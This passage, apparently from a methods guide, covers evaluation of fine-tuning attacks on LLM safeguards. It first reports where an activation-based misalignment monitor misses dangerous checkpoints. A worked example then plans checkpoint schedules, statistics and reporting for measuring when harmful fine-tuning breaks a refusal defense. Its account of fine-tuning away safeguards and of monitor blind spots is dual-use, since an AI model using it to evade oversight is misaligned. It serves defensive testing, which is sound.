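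The behavioral scores that define "dangerous" are rough. Each comes from at most 72 answers, so the 6% threshold falls between four and five misaligned answers, and one answer can change a checkpoint's label. Error rates can still be low because most checkpoints scored far from the threshold.

The monitor is much less effective as an early warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioral threshold was crossed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Because checkpoints were ten steps apart, an alarm at the same checkpoint could still have been up to nine steps early or late. The monitor is better suited to choosing which checkpoints to give a full behavioral test. A tester could run it after every step and run the full tests only on the few steps around the alarm, which would narrow down the onset with far fewer generated answers.

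Nghiem and colleagues also tested the monitor against a control. They trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training also moved the activations a long way (for Llama, 72% as far as the dangerous training did), but at most 0.5% of the resulting answers were misaligned. In this experiment, the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. Distance from the released model is therefore a poor sign of danger, and the monitor needs to track the directions in which the activations have moved.

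These results hold only under conditions close to those in which the monitor was originally fitted. When the training method changed from LoRA to full fine-tuning, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Within ten steps of full fine-tuning, before the first test after the baseline, the activations had moved nearly as far as they ever would. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it on the new model reduced the miss rate to 16%.

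The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting didn't fix this. It measures movement away from step zero, so a model that starts out misaligned may have little further to move.

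## Choosing a baseline and a schedule for a new experiment: a worked example

Suppose a laboratory has trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to resist fine-tuning attacks and wants to test the defense with a 1,000-step attack before releasing the weights. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best defenses last only several hundred. If this defense is typical, it should fail before step 1,000.

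Each step trains on eight harmful examples from a set of 8,000, so no example repeats and the curve can't contain a cycle that matches the epochs. The learning rate stays constant from the first step, so the checkpoint at step 64 is what a 64-step attack with these settings would produce, although an attacker who planned for 64 steps might choose better settings.

The harmfulness score is the share of 400 harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers count the safeguard as broken once the score reaches 30%. They take the requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions and answers. According to Zloczower and colleagues, its test portion has 18,189 unsafe prompts, which leaves plenty for retesting.

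### Four questions that need different schedules

The researchers first have to decide what they want to find out.

| Question | Tests in one run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful is the model at the end? | Steps 0, 980, 990 and 1,000 | Shows nothing about the first 979 steps |
| When does the safeguard fail? | Steps 0 and 1,000, then about ten more, each halving the remaining range | Can miss an earlier failure that recovers |
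| How harmful does the model get at its worst? | Every 20 steps, then the worst few checkpoints again on new requests | Spends many tests where nothing happens |
| What shape is the curve? | Close together at first, then at regular intervals | Locates each change only roughly |

The first schedule has three late tests because scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes averaging the final few checkpoints of each run to smooth out these fluctuations before measuring how much the runs differ.

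If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues argue, the final score mostly shows whether 1,000 steps were enough. Knowing when the safeguard fails is probably more useful to this laboratory. But the halving schedule works only if the curve never reverses, and the researchers don't yet know whether it does. They should start with a schedule that shows the curve's rough shape, then add tests based on what they see.

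### The schedule and its cost

The researchers test at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, then every 100 steps from 100 to 1,000, for a total of 18 evaluations. Consecutive tests are at most 100 steps apart, and after step 1 each test comes at no more than twice the step number of the one before. The researchers can therefore locate the start of any lasting failure to within those limits.

In a well-known precedent from pretraining, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained a family of language models and saved each one at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for 154 checkpoints per model.

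The early tests at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 make sense only because the attack has no warmup. With a 30-step warmup from zero, they would all measure a nearly untouched model. Attacks on some defenses, such as TAR, may need a warmup. If a warmup works better in a short pilot run, the researchers should move those four tests to steps such as 24, 48, 80 and 150.

The experiment has three kinds of run, each with three seeds:

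- the attack on the defended model
- a reference run on the model without the defense
- a control run, which trains the defended model on 8,000 harmless examples

Each of the nine runs needs 17 evaluations after step zero, or 153 in all. Step zero adds only two evaluations, one for each starting model, because the attack and control runs start from the same weights and the seed has no effect before training. The total is 155 evaluations, or 62,000 responses at 400 requests each. That is about 3% of what Zloczower and colleagues generated by testing 2,016 checkpoints, including some from extra undefended models, on 1,000 prompts each.

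The researchers also measure capability at every checkpoint, using 400 MMLU questions scored from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. This removes the randomness of sampled answers. In an example by Miller, removing that randomness cuts the variance of the score by two thirds.

### What more tests or fewer requests would change

The table compares the plan with some alternatives. "Smallest clear change" is the smallest difference between two checkpoints of one run that would be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level, for scores near 50%.

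| Plan | Evaluations | Responses | Precision for a lasting failure after step 100 | Smallest clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 155 | 62,000 | 100 steps | 5 points |
| Every 50 steps after step 100 | 236 | 94,400 | 50 steps | 5 points |
| 200 requests per test | 155 | 31,000 | 100 steps | 7 points |
| Both changes | 236 | 47,200 | 50 steps | 7 points |
| Five seeds instead of three | 257 | 102,800 | 100 steps | 5 points |

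The last column uses a rule of thumb from Wang. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to the standard error of a single score. Here that is 2.5 points with 400 requests and 3.5 with 200. Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold exactly for harmful requests. Two checkpoints of the same run may also be more alike than two separate models, in which case the rule would overestimate the standard error.

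Halving the interval adds 52% to the number of responses, but the chance that a test lands inside a 20-step drop after step 100 rises from 20% to 40%, assuming the drop could come at any time. Halving the number of requests saves half the responses but makes changes of 5 to 7 points too small to detect. Making both changes takes fewer responses than the original plan. It may well be the better choice for a defense that collapses suddenly, because 200 requests are enough to detect a fall from 95% refusal to 40%, though not a slow decline of a few points per interval.

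Neither change helps much with comparing the defended and undefended models, which is usually limited by the number of seeds. If scores at a given step have a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the averages of three attack runs and three reference runs must differ by about 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. With five seeds each, about 6 points would be enough.

### How large the baseline should be

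Whether the baseline needs more responses than a later checkpoint depends on how the researchers choose the requests. Suppose first that each test uses its own random sample, with n₀ responses at step zero and n at each of k later checkpoints. If individual responses have variance σ², then

variance of a change from baseline = σ²/n₀ + σ²/n

One more response at step zero lowers this by about σ²/n₀². Adding one response at every later checkpoint lowers it by about σ²/n² but takes k responses, so the gain per response is σ²/(kn²). The best split makes the two gains equal:

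n₀ = √k × n

With ten later checkpoints, the baseline should therefore have about 3.2 times as many responses as each later checkpoint. Statisticians use the same rule in experiments where several treatments share a control group. In *Unequal sample sizes according to the square-root allocation rule*, Neuhäuser, Mackowiak and Ruxton give the example of comparing fungal colonies treated with different inhibiting agents with untreated colonies.

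The square-root rule has a modest benefit. With 4,400 responses for 11 tests, an equal split gives each test 400, and the standard error of a change from baseline is 3.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The square-root rule gives step zero about 1,057 responses and each later test about 334, which reduces the error to 3.1 points. However, it raises the standard error of comparisons between later checkpoints from 3.5 to 3.9 points.

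The rule also assumes that responses vary equally at every checkpoint. That is often false for refusal, because the responses of a released model that answers only 2% of harmful requests vary little. If responses have standard deviation σ₀ at step zero and σ later, the best ratio becomes √k × σ₀/σ. With 2% compliance at step zero, 50% later and ten checkpoints, the ratio is about 0.9, so the baseline needs no extra responses. A weakly defended model that already answers 30% of the requests would need nearly three times as many responses at baseline as at each later checkpoint.

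In the planned experiment, every checkpoint gets the same 400 requests, which changes the calculation again. If the model answers each request K₀ times at step zero and K times later, the variance of the change is

D/n + R₀/(nK₀) + R/(nK)

where n is now the number of requests, D measures how much the true change differs from one request to another, and R₀ and R are the response noise at the two checkpoints. Extra responses at step zero reduce only the middle term, which is close to zero already at temperature 0. Adding 865 new requests at step zero alone wouldn't help either, because they would have no partners at the later checkpoints.

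The researchers could still sample three responses per request from each starting model. This would add 1,600 responses, less than 3% of the total, and show directly how much a score varies when the weights stay the same.

### Saving many checkpoints and testing a few

Researchers don't have to test every checkpoint they save. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), a study of how language models learn to repeat text from their prompts, tested only 18 of the Pythia models' saved checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. Anyone who wants to examine part of the training more closely can test the other checkpoints saved during that part.

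In the planned experiment, the researchers save every step up to 64 and every tenth step after that, which gives 158 checkpoints per run. They first test the checkpoints on the evaluation schedule. Suppose that with seed 1, the defended model is below the 30% threshold at step 300 and above it at step 400, while the undefended model crosses it between steps 16 and 32. The defense then multiplied the number of steps the attacker needed by between about 9 (300/32) and 25 (400/16).

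Repeated halving narrows this range. For the defended model, the researchers test steps 350 (below the threshold), 380 (above) and 370 (below), so the crossing lies between steps 370 and 380. Four more tests on the undefended model place its crossing between steps 22 and 23. If the scores were exact, the seven extra tests would have narrowed the factor from 9–25 to 16–17.

Halving needs at most five tests per run here, because no gap between scheduled tests contains more than 31 saved checkpoints. If all nine runs needed five tests, the total would rise from 155 evaluations to 200, or 80,000 responses. Testing every saved checkpoint would take 569,600 responses.

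However, the crossing that halving finds may not be the first. If the defended model had also been above the threshold from step 310 to step 330, the tests at steps 350, 380 and 370 would have given the same results. The laboratory would report a failure after step 370, although an attacker could have had an unsafe model at step 310. And if harmfulness rises above the threshold and falls back below it between steps 500 and 600, the model passes both scheduled tests and the halving never starts.

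To guard against this, the researchers can add one test to each 100-step interval of the three attack runs, 30 steps into the interval for the first seed, 50 for the second and 70 for the third. Across the three runs, tests are then at most 30 steps apart. This adds 27 evaluations. With these and all the halving, the total is 227, slightly fewer than the 236 needed to test every run at 50-step intervals.

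Large jumps that don't cross the threshold also deserve extra tests, starting with a retest of the checkpoints on either side with new requests.

### Storage for full and LoRA weights

Storing this many checkpoints is easy with LoRA but awkward without it. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving all 1,422 checkpoints from the nine runs as full models would take about 22.8 terabytes.

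With LoRA, the researchers save the original models once, then save only the small added matrices at each checkpoint. Zloczower and colleagues used rank 16 on six of the weight matrices in each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the added matrices contain 39.3 million parameters, which take up about 79 megabytes at 16 bits each. All 1,422 checkpoints would fit in about 112 gigabytes, a two-hundredth of the space that full checkpoints would need.

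| | One checkpoint | All 1,422 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 16 GB | 22.8 TB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 79 MB | 112 GB |

Full fine-tuning attacks still need testing, since they can break a safeguard that LoRA leaves intact. For these attacks, the researchers can give the evaluator its own processors, as De Lange and colleagues suggest, so that it can test a snapshot of the model while training continues. The laboratory could then keep the checkpoints around a jump and delete the rest. Deleting them limits what anyone can check later, because repeating a run with the same seed may not produce exactly the same weights.

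Continuing a run from a checkpoint requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Stored at 32 bits each, these averages add 64 gigabytes to a full checkpoint, so it makes sense to save them only every few hundred steps.

### What to decide before the first run

Researchers who can see the scores can make a defense look better than it is without meaning to. The defense would look perfect if they stopped at step 400 because it still held, or if they chose a 40% threshold after seeing a peak of 38%. They should therefore write down the schedule, the threshold, the rule for adding tests and the maximum number of extra tests before they start.

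The simplest stopping rule is to train all nine runs to step 1,000 whatever happens. Zloczower and colleagues did the equivalent with their three-epoch attacks. Stopping the attack at its strongest point can also be fair, but that rule needs its own test data, as in Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity attack.

The plan should also say what happens if 1,000 steps turn out to be too few. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks against machine-learning models, which advises checking that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't increase the attack's success. Here, if average harmfulness in the attack runs rises by more than 5 points between steps 500 and 1,000, the researchers could extend all three to step 2,000. Testing every 100 steps would add 30 evaluations. The extension should preferably use new examples rather than the same 8,000.

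Attack settings should also be chosen on data separate from the test data. Zloczower and colleagues configured four of their defenses partly by using the capability questions whose scores they later plotted, and they acknowledge that those scores are not an independent test. In the planned experiment, the pilot for choosing the learning rate should use requests that don't appear in the main test.

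Finally, the researchers should name one main comparison in advance, such as the step at which the defended and undefended models fail. Eighteen checkpoints form 153 pairs, and some will differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations without a correction for the number of comparisons, and in 4% with one.

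### What to report

For the time of failure, the main result is the pair of tested steps between which each run crossed the threshold. Here is an invented set of results:

| Run | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the defended model | 370–380 | 340–350 | No crossing seen by 1,000 |
| Reference run | 22–23 | 19–20 | 27–28 |
| Control run | No crossing seen by 1,000 | No crossing seen by 1,000 | No crossing seen by 1,000 |

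The three attack runs have no average failure time because one of them never failed. Averaging the other two would give about 360 steps but leave out the run in which the defense held to the end. Counting that run as a failure at step 1,000 would raise the average to about 570, though no run failed near that step. The median is still usable, at 370–380 steps. A defender should probably plan for the earliest failure, at 340–350 steps.

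These ranges show only where the measured scores crossed 30%. Suppose the scores for seed 1 were 21% at step 350, 28% at step 370, 33% at step 380 and 46% at step 400. With 400 requests, the 95% intervals at steps 370 and 380 both include 30%, so the true crossing could easily lie outside steps 370–380. The last score clearly below 30% is at step 350, and the first clearly above it is at step 400. The laboratory should publish both ranges, 370–380 as measured and 350–400 allowing for noise. Testing with more requests might narrow the second range, but more halving wouldn't.

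Readers also need enough detail to draw their own conclusions:

- The harmfulness and capability scores at every tested checkpoint, including step zero, separately for each seed. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score and giving the number of questions.
- The change from step zero with its 95% interval, calculated from the paired answers.
- The individual answers and the judge's labels, or at least the labels if the answers are too dangerous to publish.
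- The share of refusals and unusable answers on each test.
- The settings of the attack and the tests, including the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template and the maximum length of a reply.
- Which tests were in the original schedule and which ones the researchers added after seeing the scores.

The last item matters for any average over the run, such as Dahlgren and Muhamed's TRI. Nine of the 18 scheduled tests already fall in the first 100 steps, and halving adds tests wherever the score changes fastest, which makes the spacing even more uneven.
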